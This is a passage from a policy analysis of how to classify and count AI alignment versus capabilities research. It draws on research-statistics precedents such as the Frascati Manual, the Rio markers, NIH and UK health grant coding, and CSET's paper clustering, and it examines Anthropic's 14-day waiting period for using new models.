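Critics of the Frascati categories think they have influenced how people think about research, as well as describing it. Many policymakers came to accept a "linear model", in which innovation starts with basic research, continues with applied research and development, and ends with production and sales. Many people attribute the model to Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* argued for public funding of basic research in the United States. But Benoît Godin, a historian of research statistics, argued in *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) that it developed in three steps, through three communities of scholars, and that statistics are a main reason it survived decades of criticism.

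Godin and Lane, in *Research or Development?*, describe how the categories formed. Academics called research "pure" or "basic" if it was done to gain knowledge and "applied" if it was done to find uses. From the start, the distinction depended on the researcher's intentions and ignored the methods and results. In the 1920s, people began to speak of a sequence from basic research through applied research to development, and by the late 1940s statisticians were collecting figures on development too. A table that lists the three in that order makes it easy to conclude that more money for basic research will lead to more products.

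The OECD's manual states that the order of the types of R&D is not meant to suggest a sequence, and that experimental development can inform basic research. So Godin's criticism applies more to how people use the figures than to the definitions. It is also hard to tell how much statistics contributed to the linear model's success, because Godin and Lane themselves describe university scientists as an influential group that promoted the model.

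Godin and Lane's account of how "research" and "development" became a single total is more directly useful for AI. US officials combined the two in a 1947 government report, partly, they said, because companies' accounts did not separate them. Godin and Lane suspect that tax rules are a better explanation. They add that the merger made research spending look larger, which helped those seeking public money for it. By their figures, development makes up two thirds of R&D spending, so the combined total is three times the spending on research alone. Alignment research is similarly part of a larger total, safety research, which OpenAI relied on when it defended its 20% pledge.

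### Pasteur's quadrant

In the 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Donald Stokes accepted that motives matter but objected to treating curiosity and usefulness as opposite ends of a scale. He asked separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they seek a practical use.

| | Practical use is not a goal | Practical use is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding is a goal** | Niels Bohr, who studied the structure of atoms | Louis Pasteur, whose work on microbes served both science and medicine |
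| **Understanding is not a goal** | No famous example | Thomas Edison, the inventor |

Stokes called the work in Pasteur's quadrant "use-inspired basic research". Under the Frascati rules, a statistician would have to decide whether Pasteur's main motive was curiosity or practical use. Stokes's grid has a place for work with both motives, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. Project B could go in that quadrant if its team wants both to understand models and to inspect them.

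In *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Venkatesh Narayanamurti, Tolu Odumosu and Lee Vinsel argue that Stokes did not go far enough, because his grid keeps the words "basic" and "applied" and still classifies research only by what researchers wanted at the time. They propose the terms "discovery", which creates new knowledge and facts about the world, and "invention", which creates a new tool, device or process for a specific purpose. Each can lead to the other. James Watt, for instance, built a steam engine before anyone had formulated the laws of thermodynamics, and the engine helped give rise to that science.

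Their main evidence comes from six Nobel Prizes in Physics connected with information technology. The researchers who received the 1956 prize for discovering the transistor effect had to invent a transistor to demonstrate it. Two winners of the 2000 prize had invented ways of layering semiconductors, which improved lasers. Other physicists received the 1998 prize for using such layers to discover what looked like particles with a third of an electron's charge. That discovery contributed to the high-frequency transistors in mobile phones.

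These cases show that research can move in both directions between science and technology. They don't show how often it does, because Nobel Prizes go to exceptional successes. The new words also don't remove the problem of mixed projects. The essay describes the work behind the 2000 prize as "primarily" invention, and "primarily" is also the word that causes trouble in the Frascati definitions. The essay also recommends looking at research over decades, which somebody deciding on a grant can't do.

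Sorting AI research into "discovery" and "invention" has an advantage, because a reader can often tell them apart from the paper alone. Finding a circuit is a discovery, for example, and building a practice environment is an invention. But knowing about the circuit can help researchers either inspect a model or improve its performance, so this distinction cannot replace the one between alignment and capabilities.

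### How scientists use the label

A label that depends on motives requires someone to report them. Jane Calvert, who studies science policy, interviewed scientists and policymakers in Britain and the United States about what they meant by "basic research". In *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice* (2004), she identified six definitions then in use.

A second paper by Calvert, described by the news service Science|Business in *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006), drew on interviews with 49 researchers and policymakers. Interviewees often defined "basic research" one way and then used it another way in the same interview. One scientist used the word "basic" early in conversations with companies to make clear that a patent was unlikely during the grant. Calvert concluded that scientists could use the term to protect themselves from evaluation and from demands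 for useful results, and could also make their work appear more applied when that suited them.

Policymakers similarly moved nuclear fusion research from the applied category to the basic one because a working power station was still far off. A policymaker told Calvert that a programme classified as applied would be judged on how soon it became practical, and that calling it basic might delay that judgement. The research itself had not changed, and the people who chose the new label knew it would make their work easier to defend. The label still had some justification, since distance from use is one of the things that separate basic from applied research.

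Calvert's 49 interviews establish that people adapt the term to their audience, but they cannot show how common this is or how much it distorts national figures. *Are the concepts basic research, applied research and experimental development still useful?* (Gulbrandsen and Kyvik, 2010) provides somewhat broader evidence from two surveys of academic staff at Norwegian universities. A majority could describe their work in terms of the official categories, but most did a complex mix of different types of R&D.

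Both sides can use this result. The categories mean something to the people whose work they describe, so they aren't purely a statistician's invention. But giving each academic a single label would misdescribe part of the work that many of them do. Counting "alignment researchers" at an AI company would have the same problem. Asking people how they divide their time, or labelling their projects separately, would lose less information.

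### Why the categories survive

The distinction between basic and applied research has lasted partly because it helps governments decide what to fund. Bush argued that government should fund basic research and leave applied research to the market. Policymakers whom Calvert interviewed still made a similar argument, that companies won't invest enough in basic research because they cannot capture the returns. Narayanamurti and colleagues want to abandon the distinction, but acknowledge that it gave the US government a clear limit to its role. Calvert's suggestion of finding another term met with little enthusiasm.

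Another reason to keep old categories is that they make figures comparable over time. If a country changed its definition of basic research this year, nobody could tell whether a rise in the figures came from more research or from the new definition. The OECD has kept its definitions essentially unchanged through successive editions of the Frascati Manual. AI companies will face the same choice, and Anthropic's one-week estimate of its safety compute will become more useful if the company repeats it with the same rules.

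This defence is limited, because an unchanged definition keeps figures comparable over time only if people keep applying it in the same way. A country that relabels a large fusion programme as basic research will report a jump in basic research even though its physicists are continuing the same experiments. The figures may also be less needed than they seem. Godin and Lane write that very few official surveys still collect numbers on basic research, although the OECD recommends a breakdown by type of research for every sector.

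It therefore seems reasonable to keep the categories for statistics, as long as users know when the labelling practice changed. Funders need more confidence in each label if they use the categories to decide what to fund.

### What carries over to AI research

An AI classification can borrow only a limited amount from Frascati, because alignment and capabilities research differ in the direction of their effects, while basic and applied research differ mainly in their distance from use.

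A project halfway between basic and applied research is moderately close to use, but a project halfway between alignment and capabilities could have large effects on both, as RLHF did, or small effects on both. A single line would put these two kinds of project at the same point. Two separate questions, like Stokes's, work better here, one asking whether a project advances safety and the other whether it advances capabilities. Projects A and C would get two yeses, D would get a yes only for safety, and E probably only for capabilities. Most applications research would get two noes. Project F would need a further answer, "unknown", because a yes or no would be a guess.

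The manual's question about breadth also works differently for AI. In Frascati, a wide range of possible uses suggests basic research, which raises no concern, but in AI, improving performance across a wide range of tasks is the definition of capabilities research. Breadth can help distinguish capabilities research from applications research, but not from alignment research, because a better understanding of neural networks could have broad uses for both capabilities and alignment.

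Misclassification also has different consequences in official statistics and under a safety research quota. Moving fusion from applied to basic research leaves total R&D spending unchanged and makes nobody less safe. But a company that wrongly counts project E as safety research can meet its quota with less safety research than the quota was meant to require. The OECD says that its manual cannot advise on whether policy targets based on its indicators are appropriate, so a regulator would need to decide whether such a target is appropriate before borrowing the definitions.

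Several features do carry over:

- Recording the method and the purpose separately would avoid many arguments. Training on human preferences would be one code, and the aim of making a model honest or making it sell more would be another. A funder could then count all preference training, or only the part meant for safety, without relabelling anything.
- Judging purpose at the time of funding gives an answer when the funder needs one. It also keeps old figures stable, because later surprises do not change what the funder intended. The rules would have to say whether the funder's purpose or the researchers' purpose counts.
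- Research with no particular use in view needs its own category, as it has in Frascati. Otherwise a funder would have to call project F alignment or capabilities research with little evidence for either.

Classifying each project by one primary purpose works badly for AI research. Omitting an aircraft project's hoped-for exports makes the statistics slightly less complete, but an AI project's secondary effect may be the one a regulator most needs to know about, as with spillover under the AI Futures Project's plan. An AI classification should therefore require a secondary code, which Frascati leaves optional. Even then, the code would record only uses that the people involved foresaw, so it would miss unexpected spillover, and it wouldn't show how large any spillover was.

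## Sorting by declared purpose

A funder usually has to choose projects before any results exist, so it judges them by what applicants say they are trying to do. The funder describes the aims it will support, applicants explain how their projects serve those aims, and reviewers decide whether to believe them.

In the invented portfolio, the teams behind projects A to D all declare an alignment purpose. Team A wants a chatbot to do what people ask, team B wants to find hidden goals inside models, team C wants to help people catch errors they would miss alone, and team D wants models to keep to their developers' rules when users attack them. Team E says it wants better software agents, and team F just wants to know why networks generalise. Projects A to D cost 70 of the 100 units, so the portfolio is 70% alignment research by declared purpose. That figure would fall to 60% if the funder decided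 that D's real purpose was to counter misuse.

### From the call for proposals to the label

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners launched in 2025, shows how the procedure works. AISI reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects must aim either to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, or to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

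Project E clearly falls outside this scope. Project D also fits badly, because it counters misuse by people rather than harmful aims in the model. Project B qualifies if the team maps the model's circuits to find out whether it is planning something dangerous, but not if the team maps the same circuits to make the model faster.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the eligible scope slightly differently, as research that "contributes to AI alignment and control". A project can aim at alignment and fail to contribute to it, while the theory in project F might contribute without having that aim. The difference hardly matters in a first application, when reviewers can only guess at what the project will contribute, but it matters more when the team applies for a second grant with results to show.

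Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks with a research sponsor, who helps them complete the full application. The sponsor has time to ask what the team would do if the safety results were disappointing but the model became more capable, a question that applicants can't easily prepare for. But applicants also learn during those weeks to describe their work in the funder's terms. AISI pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on milestones, so it can notice if a project drifts from its declared purpose.

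Reviewers can check whether a team's plan fits its stated aim, even though they cannot see its motives. If team C wants to help people supervise AI, it should measure how many more errors people find with a critic's help. A plan that only measures how well a coding model performs after training on the corrected data suggests another purpose. This check works less well for project A, because the team would run much the same experiments whether it cared about obedience or sales.

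The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closer to excluding capabilities research with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme it has since closed. NSF explained that safety requires "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Systems must also withstand extreme events and be monitored for unsafe behaviour. Applicants therefore couldn't present work on accuracy as safety research just because more accurate models make fewer mistakes. NSF invested $10.9 million through the programme, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

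The programme still left room for mixed projects. The Computing Community Consortium's *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation* described it to researchers as including methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and methods for improving performance by changing that logic directly. NSF may have meant performance on safety, but on a plain reading, project B would be in scope both as a way to inspect models and as a way to make them work better.

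NSF also required researchers to specify their safety guarantees precisely and to support any claim that a system met a safety specification with rigorous evidence, from experiments, mathematical proof or both. These requirements make empty safety claims harder to sustain, but they favour problems that are easy to specify precisely. It is easier to specify that a robot must stay two metres from people than that a language model must have no hidden goals.

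Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) instead listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call for technical safety research. A list of topics relies less on applicants' accounts of their motives. The AISI and NSF descriptions set a minimum for safety but no maximum for capability gains, so a project that greatly advances both safety and capabilities can qualify.

### Climate aid and the Rio markers

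Governments have much more experience of labelling climate aid by purpose. In 1998 the OECD introduced the Rio markers, named after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, to track aid that serves the environmental treaties associated with the summit. One marker covers mitigation, which means reducing greenhouse gases, and a later one covers adaptation to a changing climate. Staff at the donor's own aid agency give each project one of three scores for each marker:

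- **Principal** means that the objective was fundamental to the project. The test is whether the donor would have funded the project, or designed it the same way, without that objective.
- **Significant** means that the donor stated the objective explicitly but had another main reason for the project.
- **Not targeted** means that the donor looked at the project and found that it did not pursue the objective.

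A solar power station built to replace coal would score "principal" for mitigation. A hospital whose designers added efficient heating would score "significant".

The markers avoid a weakness of the Frascati rule, which gives each project only one primary purpose. The same aid project can have separate scores for mitigation and adaptation. A funder of AI research could likewise use separate markers for alignment and capabilities. Team A could then admit to both aims and still be counted in the alignment total.

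The test for "principal" is also more demanding than asking applicants what they want to achieve. A company with no interest in safety would surely still train its chatbot to follow instructions, because customers want that. Alignment is therefore a significant objective of team A's project but not the principal one, however sincere the team is. Team C's critics are harder to classify, since a company might build them just to sell better coding tools. Stopping misuse is the principal objective of project D, because nobody would design the project without that aim.

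Donors have a reason to score generously. In 2009 wealthy countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and a higher score can make a government look closer to keeping that promise without any extra spending. Several groups of researchers have checked donors' scores against project descriptions. Axel and Katharina Michaelowa (2011), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, examined mitigation aid, and Weikmans and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, examined adaptation projects that donors had reported for 2012. Both found many projects labelled as climate aid with little apparent justification. The Michaelowas argued that domestic politics as well as carelessness helped explain the errors.

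*Consistent and replicable estimation of bilateral climate finance* (Toetzke et al., 2022) used a language model to classify aid projects from 2000 to 2019 by their descriptions. Its total for climate finance was well below the donors' own figure. A program applies the same standard to every country, unlike agency staff in different capitals.

None of these studies could measure what donors intended. Project descriptions in aid databases are often short, and an official may know of a climate objective that nobody wrote down. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be correct scores that were poorly documented. But random mistakes and poor documentation would not explain why the disagreements so consistently favor donors. An AI funder should expect the same bias if it lets companies score their own projects against a safety quota.

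### Turning scores into money

A government with a spending target needs to turn these scores into amounts of money. Donors generally count the whole cost of a project with a principal climate objective, but they differ over how much of a "significant" project to count. The European Union adapted the markers for its budget and gave each kind of spending a coefficient of 0%, 40% or 100%, according to how much it was expected to contribute to climate goals.

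The European Commission reported that it had met its target of spending 20% of the EU budget on climate action between 2014 and 2020, with €216 billion spent in this way. The European Court of Auditors (2022), in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget*, estimated that this figure was at least €72 billion too high. That would leave about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget, which is below the target. Farm subsidies accounted for most of the difference, because the auditors thought the coefficients credited many payments to farmers with more climate benefit than the evidence supported.

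The auditors' figure is an estimate too, and depends on which coefficients they considered reasonable. Their criticism that the method ignores spending that harms the climate is harder to dispute. A payment that cuts emissions in one way and raises them in another can still count as 40% climate spending, because the method doesn't subtract the increase. An alignment coefficient would have the same fault if it gave project A partial credit for safety and ignored how much more capable the chatbot became.

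The invented portfolio shows how much the scores and coefficients matter. The strict scorer in this table applies the OECD's test for "principal" and decides that companies would have paid for projects A and C anyway.

| Project | Cost | Score the team declares | Counted as alignment | Strict score | Counted as alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Preference training | 30 | Principal | 30 | Significant | 12 |
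| B Internal circuits | 10 | Principal | 10 | Principal | 10 |
| C AI critics | 20 | Principal | 20 | Significant | 8 |
| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 10 | Principal | 10 | Principal | 10 |
| E Practice environments for software | 25 | Not targeted | 0 | Not targeted | 0 |
| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | Not targeted | 0 | Not targeted | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **70** | | **40** |

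The strict total depends on the 40% coefficient. A funder that counted half of each "significant" project would get 45, and one that counted none would get 20. Counting these projects in full would give 70, the same total as without the stricter scoring.

Partial credit also rewards relabelling. Suppose team E adds a sentence to its proposal saying that its practice environments will help researchers study whether software agents behave safely during long tasks. The sentence may be true, but if it earns a score of "significant", the alignment total rises by 10 units even though the team's work has not changed. Tax credits for research give companies a similar incentive to describe ordinary engineering as research.

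### Asking researchers about side effects

A declaration is more useful if it also covers effects the researchers did not intend. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire for this, the "X-Risk Sheet", which researchers fill in about their own safety papers. X-risks are existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential.

On the sheet, authors explain how they intend their work to reduce such risks and how it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They must also suggest a way the work could speed up general capabilities, and tick a box if it advances any of the general goals listed. Those goals include helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so team A would have to tick the box even though it declares an alignment purpose.

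Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a way to make the safety claim more precise. They describe risk with the rough formula

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. For example, a chemical company can use less dangerous substances to reduce the hazard, build its plant far from a city to reduce exposure, and give workers protective clothing to reduce their vulnerability. In AI, they connect alignment research with reducing the hazard within a model, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness with reducing vulnerability. Team D could then say that it makes models less vulnerable to attackers, which is clearer than saying that it makes AI safe.

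They illustrate the approach with anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system meets unfamiliar situations or behaves unusually. A good detector could reveal new kinds of failure, trigger an automatic shutdown and reduce the number of false alarms that teach operators to ignore warnings. It could also make a system more reliable, which they count in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, it has

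k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability. A success rate of 90% gives one nine, and 99.99% gives four. An applicant who promised to raise a detector's success rate from 90% to 99% would be promising one extra nine, and a reviewer could later check the result. "Improving monitoring" gives the reviewer much less to check.

However, Hendrycks and Mazeika object to making every project show a direct link to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, so work that makes safety features cheaper or improves an organisation's attitude to safety may prevent accidents indirectly. This is reasonable, but a declaration is very hard to refute if reviewers accept every indirect benefit. Team F could argue that understanding generalisation will eventually help people predict how models fail, and team E could argue that better software agents will write safer code.

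The sheet also depends on candour, because researchers have to argue against their own work when they fill it in. Some will do this well, especially if nothing depends on the answer, but a researcher who might lose a grant has a reason to name only a trivial side effect. Funders could reduce this problem by having a reviewer answer the same questions separately and then discussing the differences with the applicants.

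### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun to use declared purpose to restrict its own research. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help make better AI models, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent measures as first steps towards a law that would apply to all frontier AI companies.

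An Anthropic rule classifies research by its purpose. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The rule restricts what the new model may work on, and research can continue without that model. Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on March 1. Until the middle of the month, its researchers may not ask the model to design a better training method for the next one, but they may ask an older model. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that safety and security researchers can use the new model at once. They might have it search the company's systems for weaknesses. Anthropic has found and fixed more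 than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them.

A test based on purpose suits this rule because Anthropic has to apply it on the day training ends. Nobody could measure within two weeks how much a research project will improve the next model. A ban on all research with the new model would be easier to apply, but safety researchers would then have to use weaker tools to study the new model and defend against it.

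If the six teams in the portfolio wanted to use a new model during the 14 days, the rule would clearly stop only project E, which costs 25 units. Teams B, C and D could use the model for their safety work, and so could team F, which has no particular application in mind and so isn't aiming to improve future models. Project A is harder to judge because its declared purpose is alignment, but it may also aim to make the chatbot more useful. If it does, Anthropic might decide that the rule covers it, which would raise the restricted total from 25 to 55 units.

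Project C's classification can change even if the technology stays the same. Team C may use the new model as a critic that helps people check code. If colleagues use the same critic to clean training data so that the next model writes better code, they are doing what the rule forbids. Anthropic would therefore have to check each use of the critic rather than approve the project once. If Anthropic wrongly classifies safety work as capabilities research, the project loses fairly little, because the team can carry on with an older model for two weeks.

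Amodei's proposal for legislation is worded differently and has a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. During that time, companies could not use a markedly stronger new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", as quoted by Häggström. The proposed wording doesn't refer to aims, so a regulator could read it as covering any use that makes a later model more capable, including work done for safety. On that reading, projects A, C and E, which make up 75 units of the portfolio, could all fall under the ban, and B and F might too if their findings helped to train a later model.

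Amodei chose a waiting period partly because recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have used models for years to speed up calculations on chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. A waiting period spares regulators from deciding how much automation is too much, but they still have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. For example, code that filters data could remove instructions for making weapons, or it could remove badly written text so that the next model learns faster.

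Critics have focused on the length of the 14-day wait. Häggström, a mathematician, assumes for his estimate that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, and that all progress stops during each wait. The rule would then delay that outcome by 6 × 14 = 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic may extend the wait over time.

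Forecasters have modelled the delay in more detail:

| Forecast | Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

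The first two rows are medians with wide uncertainty from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The last row is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that the delay is short because researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The forecasts are not independent, because Gould and Bostock made theirs with a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. If companies passed off some capabilities research as safety research, the real delays would be shorter.

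A longer wait would give companies more reason to get around the rule. Doing so would give a team two weeks with a slightly better model under a 14-day rule, but three months under a 90-day rule. Outsiders may be able to check some of the declared purposes. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its safety practices from inside the company. If evaluators can see what staff ask the new model to do, they could compare those requests with the declared purposes.

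Job titles will not help much in classifying research. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. By declared purpose, these people become safety researchers on the day they change teams, though many will bring the same skills and perhaps the same methods. The move may well reflect a real change in Anthropic's aims, but a count of safety staff would rise before the new teams had done any safety work.

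In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, published six days before Amodei's announcement, Jacob Brinton argues that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. This rule would avoid the need to judge a project's purpose. Anyone could check whether a company had released a model, and no team could gain access to unreleased models by redescribing its work. Brinton estimates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow AI enough on its own.

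The drawback of Brinton's rule is that it would treat all six projects alike. Teams B and D could not use an unreleased model to look for hidden goals or build better defences, even if the company could not release the model safely without those defences. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Under Brinton's rule, the researchers improving those filters could not use the new models to help.

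## Sorting by topic and method

People who don't want to rely on declared purposes can sort projects by topic and method instead. Project B studies a language model's internal circuits whether its team wants to find hidden goals or make the model faster. A program can apply topic and method labels to thousands of papers.

Health funders have sorted grants this way for about two decades, and several groups have since used similar techniques to count AI safety papers. The results depend on how accurately the program classifies text and, even more, on the choice of topics.

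### Precision and recall

To test a sorting program, people read a sample of papers and compare their judgements with the program's. Suppose they read 1,000 papers and find that 50 are about safety. The program labels 60 papers as safety, and 40 of those labels are right.

- **Precision** is the share of the program's safety labels that are right, here 40/60, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of the real safety papers that the program finds, here 40/50, or 80%.

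The program also labels 970 of the 1,000 papers correctly, but that is only 20 more than the 950 that a program would get right if it never labelled anything as safety.

A statistician can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong:

true number = number labelled × precision / recall = 60 × 0.67 / 0.8 ≈ 50

A funder deciding about one project can't use this correction, because it doesn't identify the 20 papers that the program wrongly labelled or the 10 it missed.

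Precision also falls when safety papers are rarer. If the same program searched 10,000 papers of which only 100 were about safety, it would find 80 of them. At the same rate of false alarms, it would wrongly label about 208 others as safety papers, and its precision would drop to 28%. A program that works well on papers from a safety workshop may therefore do badly on all of computer science.

Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. A program that labels papers on weaker evidence finds more of the papers that belong in a category, but it also wrongly includes more that don't. A regulator who most fears missing capabilities research would accept low precision to get high recall.

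### Keyword lists

The simplest technique is to list words that indicate a topic and search titles and abstracts for them. Toner and Acharya (2022) started from such a list in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They took terms such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" and any word beginning with "interpretab" from summaries of AI safety research, and left out terms that were too common. "Distributional shift", for example, describes the safety problem of a model encountering conditions unlike those in its training, but researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning. Searches for the remaining terms still returned groups of papers on spelling correction and electronic health records.

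The OECD has used a text search to find AI projects in government grant data. Search terms that identify AI would pick out projects D and E equally well, so a funder would need a second list of terms to separate safety from capabilities.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a more elaborate word search to report its spending by disease. Its 27 institutes and centres used to sort their own projects, sometimes by different definitions, until Congress required a uniform system in 2006. The result was Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization (RCDC), which now covers more than 280 categories, according to NIH. Kenschaft and Zuckerman (2010), in *Alternatives for Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Research, Condition, and Disease*, describe how it worked in its early years:

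1. The program matches the words in a project description to concepts in a thesaurus, so that "carcinoma" and "malignant cyst" both count as cancer.
2. It gives each concept a weight in the project. A concept in the title gets 1. Any other concept gets √k / √m, where k is the number of times it occurs and m is the number for the most frequent concept.
3. Experts have already given each category a "fingerprint", a list of concepts with weights between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each concept's weight in the project by its weight in the fingerprint and adds up the results.
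4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the project goes into the category.

Suppose a funder's fingerprint for AI safety gives "interpretability" a weight of 0.5 and "safety" a weight of 0.8, with a threshold of 1. Team B's description mentions interpretability four times and safety once, so within the project interpretability has a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of √1/√4 = 0.5. The score is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the project just misses the category. If the team adds "safety" to the title without changing the research, that concept's weight rises to 1 and the score rises to 1.3, so the project qualifies.

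Kenschaft and Zuckerman report that an evaluation of RCDC's test data from 2005 and 2006 found good agreement with experts in only a small fraction of roughly 200 categories. The largest categories, which matter most for the budget, did worst. NIH made changes afterwards, but nobody had formally evaluated them by 2010. Kenschaft and Zuckerman blame part of the problem on the category definitions, which experts at different institutes understood differently. When staff adjusted the weights to correct one project's label, they also couldn't see which other labels had changed.

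Some facts never appear in the text. NIH handles its human fetal tissue category separately because project summaries usually don't state the type of tissue. Villani (2018) explains in *Development of a New Method to Characterize the Portfolio of NIH Primary* that NIH's Office of Disease Prevention found RCDC too coarse for prevention research. The office had three analysts read and code each grant separately, then agree on a result, and it used machine learning to extend their work. An AI funder would probably need human readers too, because an abstract rarely mentions whether a company plans to train its next model on the critics' corrections.

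### Clusters of papers that cite each other

Researchers on the same problem tend to cite each other even when they use different words. CSET's Map of Science uses these citations to gather papers into clusters, and Toner and Acharya searched the map for safety research in three areas: robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, which means having a system learn its goal from people. They worked as follows:

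1. They used their keywords to find clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a listed term and at least half the papers were about AI. There were 42.
2. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of papers were relevant.

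Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. The AI clusters on the map held more than 1.9 million papers, so safety made up less than 1% of AI research by this count.

The samples also give an estimate of precision, the share of papers that were relevant. It was 96% in the largest cluster, on inputs designed to fool a model, but only 68% in a cluster on robots that learn from people. Weighted by cluster size, the estimate for all eight clusters is a little over 80%. Nobody measured recall, which would have required reading papers in the clusters that the keywords had missed. Toner and Acharya think those clusters probably contain plenty of relevant work.

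Toner and Acharya's hardest decisions show how easily a classification by topic can come to depend on the purpose of the research. They left out a cluster on "disentanglement", which trains models to represent the world in cleaner, more separate concepts. This often makes models easier to interpret, but researchers often do it for other reasons. They included research on robots that learn by imitating people, although much of it aimed to make robots more responsive rather than to solve a safety problem.

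Clusters also change as new papers add citations. CSET updated its map before Toner and Acharya published, and their eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Each had a fairly close match on the new map, which is good enough for following a field over time. But such changes would be awkward for a funder, because grantees could lose a label when other researchers started citing different papers.

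### Programs that apply a definition

People can also sort research without word lists by defining each category, labelling some examples, and training a program to classify the rest. The UK Health Research Classification System came to work this way. It codes each grant by area of health and disease, with 21 categories, and by type of research activity, with 48 categories ranging from basic biology to the running of health services. Funders submitted more than 23,500 projects for the UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), and a program coded roughly half of them.

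The company Digital Science had trained the program on grants that people coded for 2014. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2018* (2020) compared the program's results with human coding. For biomedical grants from the Medical Research Council, the share of money in each category usually differed by 1–2%, and by 3–4% at most. This test was somewhat easy, because a third of the grants were also in the training data. The program did much worse on social science, where it fully coded only 68% of grants and the shares differed by up to 18%.

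It also gave health codes to almost half the grants from the council that funds biology, though the council had submitted only about 11% of them as health research. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration suspects false positives, because research on farm animals shares much of its vocabulary with medicine. Safety and capabilities papers have even more vocabulary in common. A program trained on papers from AI companies might do badly on papers by philosophers or security engineers, whose vocabulary would be rare in its training data.

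Grants that don't fit a specific disease go into the category "generic health relevance". Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)* explains that basic science and genetics often go there, and the category accounted for a quarter of spending in 2022. Project F would need a similar category, which could grow large if coders used it whenever they were unsure.

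The British system divides the cost of a mixed project equally among its codes, so the totals add up to the amount spent. In the United States, NIH counts the full cost in every category that fits. Suppose a coder marks A and C as both safety and capabilities, B and D as safety, E as capabilities and F as generic. The British method gives safety 45 units, capabilities 50 and generic research 5. NIH's method gives safety 70 and capabilities 75, which add up to 145 units in a portfolio of 100. Each of NIH's totals makes sense on its own, but they can't be used for a quota that divides up a budget.

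CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a similar program for AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs well in real use, "with minimal adverse side effects". Staff labelled articles using this definition, which they revised several times. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained the program on those labels. The 74% applies to the individual rules, so the finished program's precision could be higher or lower. ETO acknowledges that the program sometimes produces false positives.

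ETO's definition excludes work that improves the accuracy or efficiency of AI in general, even though accuracy matters for safety. Articles are also less likely to qualify if their main evidence is higher benchmark scores. This is a useful rule of thumb for finding capabilities research because readers can apply it without knowing the authors' motives.

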